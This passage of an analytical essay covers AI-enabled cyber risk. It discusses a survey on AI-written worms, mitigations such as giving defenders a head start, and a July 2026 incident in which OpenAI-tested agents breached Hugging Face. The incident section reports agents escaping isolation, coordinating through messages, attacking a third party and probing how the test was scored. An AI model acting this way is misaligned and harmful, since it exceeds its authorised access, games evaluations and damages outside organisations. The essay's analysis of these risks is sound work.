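In the second scenario, the median estimate of the probability that at least one worm would do $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Even $20 billion a year would equal two attacks as costly as the highest usual estimate for NotPetya. Using their own model, Halstead and Righetti estimated an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but they counted only the first major worm. The tripling is a rough judgement rather than a measured risk, because there were so few respondents and the hypothetical was so specific.

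The survey also predates the models of 2026. While it was running, AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos then proved far better. Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had yet met the survey's condition, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it. The median expert had expected AI to meet the condition in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, and both dates now look late.

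Respondents also considered two ways to reduce the risk. A company could keep its model on its own servers with safeguards, or it could give trusted defenders the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median expert and forecaster thought either would help, but respondents disagreed about how much. Several doubted four months was enough. Owners are often slow to install patches, so many machines could still be vulnerable when the head start ended.

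### The attack on Hugging Face and the comparison with 1988

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI was running the agents itself but learned of their likely role a week too late to stop the attack, whereas Knight's staff saw within minutes that something was wrong.

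METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes one agent's message: "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" The agent had met an obstacle and suggested another way to reach its goal, which the Morris worm could not do.

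Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, called the incident the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The claim is hard to believe if he meant the damage, because NotPetya cost billions of dollars and disrupted companies across the world. It is more plausible as a judgement about what the attack revealed and may lead to. The Morris worm was also an accident that people could examine afterwards, and it led to the founding of CERT.

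The agents in the July attack shared information and changed their methods, while the Morris worm followed rules its author had written in advance, so the comparison doesn't make the attack another example of an unintelligent program out of control. Someone who thinks the agents had a degree of general intelligence can accept everything that happened in July and still believe that people can control worms and routers. The attack does make the Conficker case less reassuring, since the agents did not need a person to write them an update.

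A company that loses control of its agents will usually want to stop them. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, suggested that "swarms of agents" that malicious people deploy on purpose were a more troubling prospect. The attackers would then control the off switch, so the victims would have to defend themselves without it, as NotPetya's victims did.

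The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the agents' messages deserve the same analysis as Morris's code. They do, but they are less useful for predicting the next attack. Every copy of the worm followed the same code, so people who had read it could find one defence against all of them. The messages record only what this group of agents did in July, and another group using the same model could find a different way round the same obstacle.
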